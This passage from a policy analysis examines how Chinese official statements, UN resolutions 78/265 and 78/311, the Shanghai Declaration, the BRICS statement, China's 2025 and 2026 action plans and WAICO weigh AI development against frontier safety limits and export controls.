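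The link from inequality to conflict is less well supported. None of these speakers traced a war to a gap in AI, and the correlation between poverty and war that UNDP reported has the same limits here as for the 2014 maxim. Spreading the technology can also make fighting easier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that in the recent conflict between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against another for the first time. He concluded that AI makes states readier to use force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Asif spoke for one of the parties, but his conclusions would apply to any two rivals that both acquire such weapons. The exclusion claim must therefore distinguish AI for clinics from AI for drones, though the same engineers can often build both.

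The exclusion claim is relevant to one danger at the frontier. Bengio warned the Council that AI as capable as humans could shift the balance of power towards a few companies, countries or individuals. A monopoly over the strongest systems would be dangerous even if they worked perfectly, because their owners could misuse them. Having more frontier developers is the obvious remedy, but it also creates more places where people might lose control of AI. Anyone who fears both dangers has to decide which is larger, and the exclusion claim doesn't help with that. Ordinary capacity-building doesn't change the balance of power much, since training civil servants in fifty countries would leave the strongest models with the same few companies.

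### Barriers as the greater danger

Near the end of the October 2024 statement, Fu accused "individual countries" of stretching the idea of national security in order to strangle other countries' technology businesses. He was criticizing the policy of "small yard and high fence", American officials' phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. He said the small yard had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain" that disrupted supply chains, widened development gaps and slowed technological progress. In his boldest claim, he said China was particularly worried that these "man-made divisions" would be more detrimental to international peace and security than the risks of technology itself.

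Fu's statement comes closer to the negative form of the maxim than any other official statement discussed so far, because it ranks the technology's own risks below another danger. But the danger he ranked higher was barriers, not lack of development, and he was speaking about new technology in general. The technological harms he had described were online crime, deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI in warfare, and it is at least arguable that barriers are worse than those. He did not weigh barriers against a catastrophic loss of control, so his statement does not support the claim that export controls are worse than runaway AI. In the same speech, he insisted that AI remain under human control "at all times".

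Other Chinese statements are milder:

- Ambassador Shen Jian, addressing the General Assembly's disarmament committee that same month, listed bloc confrontation and fragmentation beside militarization as growing risks in cyberspace. He did not rank them in that passage of *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2024).
- In December 2024 Fu objected to decoupling mainly on economic grounds.
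- Ma rejected "high fences around a small yard" in September 2025, but the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), mentions only opposition to unilateralism and protectionism.
- On 24 November 2026 Fu asked states to protect every country's right to peaceful technology and to avoid "inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's report contains no ranking.

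Fu gave a more specific mechanism in September 2026. Xinhua reported him saying that exclusive circles force countries to take sides, split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, and that this creates serious hidden dangers for global security. The concern is plausible, because if two blocs test models in different ways, engineers in one may not understand a warning from the other. But an attack that works on one bloc's systems may fail on the other's, so incompatibility could also contain some accidents.

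A race between rivals is a more persuasive mechanism. Russia's representative told the UN Security Council in 2025 that trying to outpace rivals in AI without matching efforts on safety could threaten humanity's future as an arms race does. Export controls might intensify such a race by convincing the targeted country that it must catch up whatever the consequences. Liu and Xu describe China concentrating its resources on chips and other core technologies under Western restrictions, but they do not report that this led it to neglect safety. If the controls do push developers to shorten their tests, the argument against barriers applies directly to frontier risk.

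#### The security case for export controls

The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026. It restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and began to require licences for five more countries (Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil), according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which said the purpose was to prevent Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Members of Congress were meanwhile asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips.

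One reason for such rules is that the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and the seller cannot supervise how a customer uses it. Customers can rent computing power over the internet without importing the chip, which explains why the controls spread to third countries. Chips are also easier to control than most of what goes into AI. Anyone can quickly copy a model or a data set, but only a few companies make advanced chips, and officials can count the chips.

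The possible harm is also severe. Bengio told the Council that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop, and Lammy feared that hostile actors could obtain new weapons of that kind. If more computing power brings those capabilities closer, a government has a reason to withhold it from a military rival, even if trade and development suffer somewhat. Controls might also limit how many organisations can train frontier models.

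This is a serious reply to Fu, but it has weak points. The burden falls partly on bystanders, since Indonesian and Brazilian companies now face licensing because of what Chinese customers might do in their countries. That is close to Fu's complaint about the rights of small and medium-sized states. The controls may also lead the target country to make its own chips, in which case the number of frontier developers won't fall for long. Export controls also differ from a frontier limit because they restrict who may buy chips, not how the buyer builds AI. A careless laboratory in a favoured country can therefore get chips that are denied to a careful one elsewhere.

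The two sides are closer in principle than their language suggests. In the October 2024 statement, Fu asked for peaceful use by developing countries without discrimination "while advancing non-proliferation goals". Non-proliferation means keeping some technology away from some people, so Fu accepts that governments may sometimes withhold it. The two sides disagree about how much governments may withhold and who decides. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke directly after Ma in September 2025. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI and instead offered American AI technology to allies and trade partners.

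Checking Fu's ranking would require estimating how much the barriers raise the chance of war or of a careless race, and how much freer trade in chips would raise the chance of catastrophic misuse. Fu gave neither estimate, so the ranking is a political judgement.

### An illustration with numbers

Progress against one kind of danger can leave another unchanged, as a small calculation with invented figures illustrates.

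Suppose ten countries each face a 20 percent chance every year of one serious AI-assisted breach. The expected number of breaches is 10 × 0.20 = 2 a year. If capacity-building halves the chance in every country, the expected number falls to 10 × 0.10 = 1. Helping these countries does not change the risk at a frontier developer elsewhere, which has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing control of a system. If a second developer with the same risk appears, and the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one loss of control rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent.

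| Yearly figure | At the start | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in the ten countries | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 89.3% | 65.1% |
| Chance of loss of control, still one frontier developer | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of loss of control, after a second developer appears | 1% | 1.99% |

The second row matters for the weak-links claim because the metaphor suggests that one breach is enough to endanger everyone. If so, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one breach, which falls only from 89.3 to 65.1 percent (again assuming independence). If each breach instead harms only the country where it happens, the expected number of breaches is the right measure, and capacity-building removes half the harm. The more literally one takes the metaphor, the less an even improvement across ten countries achieves, and the more sense it makes to start with the worst-defended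 country.

The two dangers also differ in severity, which a count of incidents doesn't show. Capacity-building prevents one expected breach a year, while the second developer raises the expected number of losses of control by 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.02. If a loss of control did 100 times as much harm as a serious breach, the two effects would cancel out (1 ÷ 0.01 = 100). Above that ratio, the world would be worse off on balance. For a catastrophe that killed millions of people, a ratio of 100 looks low. This comparison counts only against a programme that both builds capacity and creates a second developer, because teaching ten governments to secure their networks does not create a frontier developer.

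The calculation assumes that the developer's risk stays at 1 percent, although more capable systems may be harder to control. It also assumes that the second developer has no effect on the first, although competition might make both more careless or shared research might make both safer. China already has frontier developers, so how further development changes the risk at those developers matters more than whether to add another.

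### When development would reduce frontier risk

The weak-links claim is a reason to expect fewer breaches in the ten countries, provided that the help includes defence. The exclusion claim is about those countries' dependence and grievances, which the calculation leaves out. Neither claim is a reason to expect the 1 percent to fall. The governing-capacity claim could be one, because a government able to test frontier models might find a dangerous fault in time. The argument against barriers could also be one, if lower barriers led rivals to race less.

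The governing-capacity claim holds at the frontier only if methods of control improve at least as fast as capabilities. A series of models from one developer would be evidence of this if each new model was more capable than the last and could also be corrected more reliably. More computing power or more AI engineers would not be evidence, since either could speed up improvements in both capabilities and control.

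Somebody would also need the authority to act on the test results. Without a rule like the one delaying each release by six months for outside testing, a country with excellent testers might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop the company from releasing it. China's 2023 rules exempt research, so they give even the country's best testers no power to stop a training run. More development will not give testers that power, because only legislators can grant it.

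For two equally safe frontier developers to pose no more risk together than the 1 percent a year that one posed alone, each must lower its yearly risk to about 0.5 percent, since 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 is roughly 1 percent. A newcomer that stays at 1 percent cannot reduce the total, even if its research makes the older developer perfectly safe. To justify a new frontier laboratory, its backers would therefore have to show that it will be much safer than the existing one has been, or that it will replace that one, and not just that it will contribute to safety research.

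Easing export controls would reduce frontier risk only if the developers who gained access used some of the relief to test more carefully instead of putting it all into larger training runs. Rivals would want proof of that. Bengio told the UN Security Council that agreements between countries that do not trust each other need technology for checking compliance, and that researchers are still developing it in both software and hardware. Trading access for verified testing would address part of Fu's complaint and part of the American security case. China would have to accept a frontier limit that foreigners could inspect, and the United States would have to accept that a rival with more chips might be safer than one with fewer.

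## How declarations and UN texts order development and frontier limits

People drafting a declaration or resolution have less freedom to rank dangers than a diplomat speaking to the Security Council, because they must decide which article comes first, which verb goes with each promise and whether a promise carries a number. China has issued or joined many such texts since October 2023. If the maxim orders Chinese priorities, the drafting choices in them should reflect it. The maxim does not appear in any of the seven main texts, in either its positive or negative form.

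To count as a frontier limit, a provision must identify the systems it covers, assign someone to check them and set a consequence for failure. The testing rule with the six-month delay meets that standard, provided that a model that fails the tests stays unreleased. All of these texts mention safety or risk, but a statement in favour of safe and controllable AI is not enough to count as a limit.

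### The Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Permanent Mission to the UN then circulated it with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). This made the initiative a UN document but gave it no legal force, since states don't vote on such letters. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is suitably modest and introduces its list of proposals with "we would like to suggest the following".

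The preamble calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", the 2014 formula, but the eleven proposals that follow put other subjects before development. The first is a people-centred approach "on the premise of ensuring social security", which here means protecting society from harm. The second is national sovereignty, and the third covers misuse by terrorists and prudence in military AI. The equal right to develop AI is fourth, testing is fifth, and help for developing countries is last.

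The fifth proposal matters most for frontier AI. In it, China favours "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and wants developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, "always" would bar a laboratory from building any system it could not show how to stop, but the proposal does not state such a ban. It also defines no risk levels, names no tester and attaches no consequence to a failed test, so it outlines a way to limit frontier AI without setting a limit.

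The text is blunter about barriers, opposing exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese version is narrower than the English because it objects to obstructing other countries' AI "maliciously" (恶意), a word the English translation omits twice. A government that restricted chip exports on safety grounds could reply to the Chinese version that it meant no malice, a defence the English version doesn't allow.

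Overall, the Initiative supports the mutual-dependence reading, though one proposal, to use AI technologies to prevent AI risks and raise the "technological capacity for AI governance", fits the precondition reading. The Initiative also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, without proposing a date or any powers for it.

### How Beijing and Washington came to back each other's resolutions

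On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, which American diplomats had drafted and China co-sponsored. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China's support, according to Axios' *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote* (2024). The Americans also took comments and changes from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, they added language on threats to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access to new technology. The White House said in Sullivan (2024), *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, that the effort took nearly four months and that the text addressed many developing countries' priorities, including capacity-building.

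Before China introduced its own resolution, Washington had already accepted that safe AI and wider access to AI belong in the same document, which was a good part of China's case. China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July. Fu Cong called the two resolutions "complementary", describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Member states held four rounds of consultations on the Chinese resolution, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

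The United States was not among the sponsors listed on the tabled draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. By the day of adoption it was one of more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission, said that, as a result of the negotiations, the Chinese text furthered the approach Washington had set out in March.

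The Chinese resolution includes language from both sides. It repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy", which the Americans had taken from a presidential order on AI, and most of its paragraphs address China's concern with the AI divide. The agreement did not extend to investment or chips. On the day of adoption, Fu thanked the United States but also attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He said such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment that the resolution called for, a phrase vague enough for the United States to sponsor despite the proposed rule.

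#### What the consensus text leaves out

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the final text of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) contains no funding commitment. Of its 15 operative paragraphs, six begin with "calls upon" and five with "encourages". The strongest verb is in the first, where the Assembly "resolves" to bridge the AI divide. The only deadline is for a report by the secretary-general on the difficulties developing countries face in AI capacity-building, due at the session that opened in September 2025 and to be funded "within existing resources".

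The word "risks" occurs in two operative paragraphs. The first includes "minimizing its risks" among its aims, and the seventh encourages states to consider benefits and risks when they scale up tools such as open-source AI. The preamble also warns of AI systems "without adequate safeguards" and lists evaluation and testing among the stages of a system's life, but it only describes these stages and requires no one to test. The resolution contains nothing on human control, loss of control, capability thresholds or accident reporting, and it expressly excludes military AI. The omission of human control is the most surprising, since China had included it in its own Initiative nine months earlier.

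This is partly because the resolution is about capacity-building, so it naturally dwells on skills and infrastructure. The American resolution, adopted in March, covered safety at more length. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), an account for the American Society of International Law, it encourages measures to prevent and mitigate risks before anyone deploys an AI system. But it created no rules and started no process for writing any. The two resolutions may complement each other, but neither contains a frontier limit, even though Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" when she welcomed the American one.

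One line in the preamble of 78/311 sounds like the maxim, calling the eradication of poverty "the greatest global challenge for sustainable development". This is stock UN language from the 2030 Agenda, the development programme that member states adopted in 2015, and it ranks obstacles to development rather than dangers in general. The resolution best fits the precondition reading because its premise is that countries without connectivity and skills cannot benefit from AI or take much part in governing it. It offers no guidance for cases where faster development and safer development conflict.

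### Shanghai and New York, July to September 2024

Later in the same week, Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, released the Shanghai Declaration at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024). In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes it as an extension of the 2023 Initiative. The published text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is worded like a treaty ("We agree", "We decide") but names no parties, so it is unclear who agreed to it.

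The Declaration offers mixed evidence that development ranks above safety. "Promoting AI development" is the first of its five sections and "Maintaining AI safety" the second, but arguably the two firmest verbs in the document are in the safety section. That section uses "resolve" for strengthening cybersecurity and "decide to jointly combat" for the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. The development section mostly uses "agree" for things to be promoted and "will" for things to be established.

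The Declaration uses a weaker verb, "encourage", for testing based on risk levels, which countries would set up "in light of their national conditions". It puts human decision-making and supervision in a subordinate phrase. It attaches great importance to safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". This pattern resembles China's domestic rules of 2023, in which ministries kept controls on content but eased them for research. The Declaration contains no frontier limit, sum of money, date or new body. Its preamble favours promoting AI "while ensuring safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", which is the mutual-dependence reading.

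In September, China and Zambia hosted a meeting in New York on capacity-building with representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations. Foreign minister Wang Yi launched the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan there. "The priority now", he said, was to carry out resolution 78/311 and bridge the AI divide (Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). No other text has a plainer statement of priority. But the meeting was about capacity-building, and he went on to ask for a "comprehensive and balanced approach" to governance. When he listed what governance concerns, he named safety before capacity-building.

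The plan is a Chinese offer, so it is at most a political commitment by China. The full text, in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, lists five goals and ten actions, with safety last in both lists. In nine of the ten actions, China or its government "is ready to" do something. Only two use "will hold", and both concern training, including ten workshops by the end of 2025. This difference in wording is a fair guide to what a developing country could hold China to.

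Its safety goal goes further than anything in the Shanghai Declaration. It states China's support for international frameworks for assessing AI risk under the UN and adds, "Conduct joint risk assessment on AI R&D and applications". The mention of research and development matters because China's own 2023 rules exempt that stage. It would be a considerable step for foreign experts to help assess a frontier model in training.

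The plan includes joint assessment in its goals but omits it from the matching action, in which China is ready to share "policies and technical practices" in testing and to "jointly address" risks. Sharing a testing method with Zambia does not let Zambian or UN experts examine a Chinese model. The plan therefore stops short of a frontier limit. It fits the precondition reading because most of its effort goes into the capacities that countries would need before they could govern AI.

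### BRICS and the Global Action Plan, July 2025

The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in early July 2025. They called its contents "guidelines", limited them to non-military uses, left it to domestic or international frameworks to apply them, and said they would remain open to revising them. Among these texts, only the BRICS statement and resolution 78/311 have identifiable government backers besides China.

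The articles begin with sovereignty, the role of the UN and the right to development, followed by markets, data and access to technology. Ethics and safety come in the fourth group. The leaders "firmly support" every country's right to benefit from AI and develop its own research, and in one heading they call digital sovereignty and the right to development "central" to global AI governance. On safety, they "acknowledge the need" for responsible AI and undertake to "prioritize human supervision". They say countries should address immediate and long-term risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves each government to judge its own developers.

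Near the end, the leaders discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The other six texts don't mention it. Although the heading refers to "a prudent approach", the paragraph is about growth and distribution rather than a frontier limit. The leaders say researchers should develop AGI ethically and responsibly, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth". The danger they name is that a few actors might monopolize it, deepening inequality and dependence. They don't mention loss of control, although having more developers, the obvious remedy for a monopoly, would make it more likely.

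This makes the BRICS statement the closest of the seven to the priority reading, though the leaders never wrote that safety should give way. The statement is also not a purely Chinese document, since Brazil and India have their own reasons to resent dependence on a few foreign companies.

Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at that year's conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration's own AI action plan came out. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025), Graham Webster of Stanford University said that the plan did not commit the Chinese government to anything specific and that no other government had signed on. The plan supports two UN bodies by name, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but others had already proposed both.

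The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts safety at point 10 of 13, after opportunities, innovation, industry, infrastructure and data. The second point encourages "bold experimentation". The safety point is still more detailed than its equivalents in the earlier texts. It includes timely risk assessment, a "widely recognized safety governance framework", management by category and tier, a system for testing risks, shared information about threats, emergency response, and research to make AI more interpretable. The verbs don't indicate a ranking, because the plan uses "we need to" for both data centres and risk tests.

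The plan has safety provisions elsewhere too. It says public bodies should regularly assess the AI they use in services such as health care. Its capacity-building point includes platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. Its point on open source calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some technology should not flow openly. This is a small concession to the logic of export controls from a government that objects to them, but the plan does not define "sensitive".

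Together, the tiers, the tests and the shared framework would provide much of what a frontier limit needs. But the plan does not set the level of danger at which a developer must stop, or give anyone the authority to enforce it. A government could carry out all 13 points and still let a company release a model that had failed every test. The plan supports the mutual-dependence reading more firmly than the Shanghai Declaration does.

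### Xi in Shanghai and Sun in Xi'an, 2026

Xi's address of 17 July 2026 has no legal force, but Chinese officials treat such speeches as instructions. The official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), covers four points in this order: openness and innovation-driven development, risk, respect for different civilizations, and global governance, including capacity-building.

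On risk, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He ended that point by opposing the "overstretching" of national security, which put China's case against export controls inside the passage on safety. He mentioned loss of control later, near the close, saying governments "must" keep refining measures to prevent it. He also used "must" about helping the Global South, so the word is weak evidence that he gave loss of control special priority.

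Specialists were more interested in his choice of terms than in his verbs. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, thought that his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) might reflect worry about AI systems behaving unpredictably. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI or as a formality in a list, and considered its greater prominence here a meaningful change.

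English readers may miss some of this because anquan can mean either "security" or "safety". In the official English version, Xi asks "how to ensure security" when algorithms take part in decisions. The Sinocism translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), renders the same phrase (安全如何保障) as "how is safety to be guaranteed?" "Safety" suits a question about thinking machines better, since "security" is more likely to make a reader think of hackers.

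Xi pledged that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. The last pledge concerns anquan in the everyday sense, since the system protects people from storms. Xi made no similarly specific pledges to support the passage on human control. He did not say which agency would run the early-warning system for AI, what it would monitor or when it would start. The speech sets no frontier limit, although the systems he asked for could detect the need for one. Like the 2025 plan, the speech supports the mutual-dependence reading.

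Government departments led by the NDRC published an action plan on AI cooperation the same day. The plan covers eight areas, including data supply, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

#### "When security is not guaranteed"

The strongest official statement of the reverse claim came five weeks later. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke in Xi'an on 21 August to an audience that included the UN's deputy secretary-general. "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development," he said in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026). He compared development and security to the two wings of a bird. He also supported the claim by citing a risk from frontier AI, which Chinese officials seldom do in this context,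 saying that some AI models "are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure".

Sun's sentence and the maxim can both be true. If a country without development is insecure, and a country without security cannot develop, then a country that lacks both is stuck, and help with either might let it progress. For a country already at the frontier, though, the maxim makes every delay look dangerous, while Sun's view implies that a delay could protect development. On that view, six months of testing would be a small sacrifice to avoid a disaster with one model, which might halt the whole industry.

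Sun didn't take the argument that far. He listed the 2023 rules on generative AI, the national safety framework and the law now in preparation as proof that China attends to security, but he proposed no threshold or mandatory test. The idea that development depends on security wasn't new, since Xi had called security a condition for development in 2014. Sun put it in the negative, as flatly as the maxim states that security depends on development. His wording shows that an official can use the doctrine's language to defend a frontier limit if the leadership ever wants one.

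### Verbs and commitments compared

| Text | On development or access | On testing or human control | Most concrete commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Countries "should have equal rights" to develop AI | "Should promote" testing by risk level; developers should "ensure" human control | None |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | "Resolves" to bridge the AI divide | No duty to test; no mention of human control | One report by the secretary-general |
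| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "Agree to actively promote" research and development | "Encourage" countries to set up testing | None |
| Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | "Ready to" build infrastructure; "will hold" training | "Conduct joint risk assessment", as a goal only | Ten workshops by the end of 2025 |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | "Firmly support" the right to AI's benefits | "Will prioritize human supervision" | None |
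| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "Need to speed up" infrastructure | "Need to" assess risks and build a testing system | None |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | "Should seize" the opportunity; "will provide" training | "Ensure" human control; "must" refine measures against its loss | 5,000 training places, six centres, weather warnings for 30 countries |

The verbs are mixed evidence, and some of the differences between them may come from translation. The last column is more consistent. Every numerical Chinese commitment is about training, applications or other help for developing countries, and no text gives a number for safety research, tests of frontier models or inspectors.

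Practical reasons explain some of this imbalance. Training places are easy to count and promise, while a limit on frontier AI would bind China's companies and might leave American ones free. But China could have made useful promises that did not depend on a rival, such as testing its own most capable models for loss of control before release, publishing the results, or inviting foreign experts to observe. Instead, it made numerical commitments on capacity-building in both 2024 and 2026, and that choice is better evidence of a priority than anything in the texts' wording.

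### Whether the order of articles matters

The position of the safety articles is weak evidence by comparison. Safety or testing is fifth of eleven proposals in the 2023 Initiative, second of five sections in the Shanghai Declaration, last in the Capacity-Building Action Plan, tenth of thirteen points in the 2025 plan and second of four in Xi's speech. These positions vary too much to reflect a consistent ranking. Capacity-building also comes after safety in the Initiative, the 2025 plan and the speech, so if earlier meant more important, China would care less about the capacity-building programmes it pays for than about the tests it has only recommended.

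The American-drafted resolution 78/265 uses a similar order, with the paragraph on digital divides and help for developing countries before those on human rights and safe AI. Nobody takes this as proof that Washington ranked development above safety in 2024. A text that needs the votes of 193 states, most of them developing countries, tends to open with what developing countries want. The forum also matters. At a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, on identifying risks and building policies that include safety testing. Order is also a poor guide to priority in Sun's speech, where he kept Xi's order, with development first, and then said that without security there would be no development.

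So the order is mostly diplomatic convention. This doesn't undermine Lu's observation, which compares leaders' speeches with earlier leaders' speeches rather than with resolutions or action plans. A change within the same kind of text can still be meaningful.

China is only partly responsible for the lack of frontier limits. The consensus of 2024 had broken down by February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according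 to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The United States would have opposed a Chinese proposal for binding thresholds, so China could have made one at little risk, but could also easily choose not to.

Some Chinese scholars want more than their government has put in these texts. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report for the Shanghai conference of July 2026, Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University found that AI policy around the world had shifted from safety towards development, citing the international AI summits in Paris and India. They favoured flexible rules for ordinary uses of AI but red lines for a few intolerable risks, with ways of tracing and assigning responsibility. The first such risk they named was the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems.

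## What capacity-building programmes and WAICO do about safety

China's firmest promises on AI are to train people and open centres, so their effect on safety depends largely on what the courses teach. A civil servant might learn to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to use one to forecast harvests. Both count as capacity-building, but only the first would help a government administer a rule like the six-month testing rule.

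### The Group of Friends

China and Zambia lead the UN "group of friends" for AI capacity-building, an informal set of countries that promote the cause together. Fu, China's ambassador, said on 5 May 2026 that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives from member states. China's 2024 action plan had promised ten workshops by the end of 2025. The group's three workshops don't show that China missed this target, because China could hold some of the ten outside the group.

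Fu was speaking at a meeting on AI in engineering at UN headquarters. More than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organizations attended, and experts discussed engineering, deep-space computing and international cooperation, according to *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026) from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fu's three points concerned AI applications, practical cooperation on technology and talent, and the role of the UN. He didn't mention safety or risk, although at the Security Council he had insisted on human control "at all times". The meeting's subject partly explains this, but an ambassador who thought of testing as part of capacity-building could still have mentioned it.

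The group's next workshop, in Zhejiang province at the end of May, came closer to addressing safety. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs co-hosted it, and the title included "governance" as well as "capabilities". Li Junhua, who heads the department, told participants that AI brought new risks and that very few countries had rules for its ethical and responsible use in public administration. But according to the UN's *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, he saw the harm as economic, because the lack of rules kept small firms from using AI and might slow progress towards the UN's development goals.

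This reasoning is much the same as that behind the Chinese researchers' "safety core" for AI Plus, and it has the same limit. It is a stronger argument for teaching data protection or how to buy AI for public services than for teaching what to do when a system stops responding to correction.

### Training places, application centres and the Geneva network

Xi's pledges in July 2026 included 5,000 training places over five years and AI application centres with six regional groupings. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) names four of the six: ASEAN, the African Union, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping in Eurasia. It describes the training as delivered through the centres, whereas Xi listed the two separately.

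The places come to 1,000 a year. Split evenly among the 37 founding members of WAICO other than China, they would give each country about 27 a year, and fewer if China spreads them across all developing countries. For a country with nobody who can test a model, 27 people a year would be a good start on a national testing office. So the number of places limits safety less than the choice of subjects does, though a "place" may also mean a seat at a seminar lasting a few days.

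CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentioned the 5,000 places together with the launch of WAICO. But Xi made the pledge on China's behalf, so Chinese ministries will presumably choose the subjects without a vote by WAICO's other members.

The UN has a separate programme, the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which opened on 5 July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. CGAIG represents China in the network, as CGAIG's executive director, Chen Zhimin, wrote for the state broadcaster CGTN (Chen (2026), *AI for good, co-creating the future*). More than 20 countries had nominated centres by 17 July, according to Guterres (2026), *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*. The secretary-general also planned to recommend a Global Fund for AI to serve developing countries.

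In that speech, Guterres treated capacity and safety as two priorities, in that order. Under safety, he called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment and said no AI system should reach a child before somebody has proved it safe. Requiring proof of safety before release, even for only one group of users, goes further than any of the Chinese programmes. But he didn't assign any testing to the new network.

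The network could do such work, and some of its Chinese members might want it to. Yao Xu and colleagues at CGAIG wrote in July 2026 that good cooperation should go beyond buying equipment and short-term training. They listed six areas for long-term work, starting with local computing infrastructure and ending with safety evaluation tools. A centre in Kenya with its own evaluation tools could test a model in local languages, which a laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco may never have done. On 17 July members of the network met in Shanghai for a round table on capacity-building and international cooperation, according to CGAIG's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026).

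### WAICO from proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

A year later guidelines were no longer at the top of the list. CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster's news service, reported three priorities for the organization after the signing ceremony:

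- **Capacity-building:** policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries share in the benefits of AI.
- **Matching supply with demand:** industrial cooperation, AI Plus projects suited to each country, and open-source development.
- **Support for the UN:** work on its development goals and on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and towards a fairer system of global governance.

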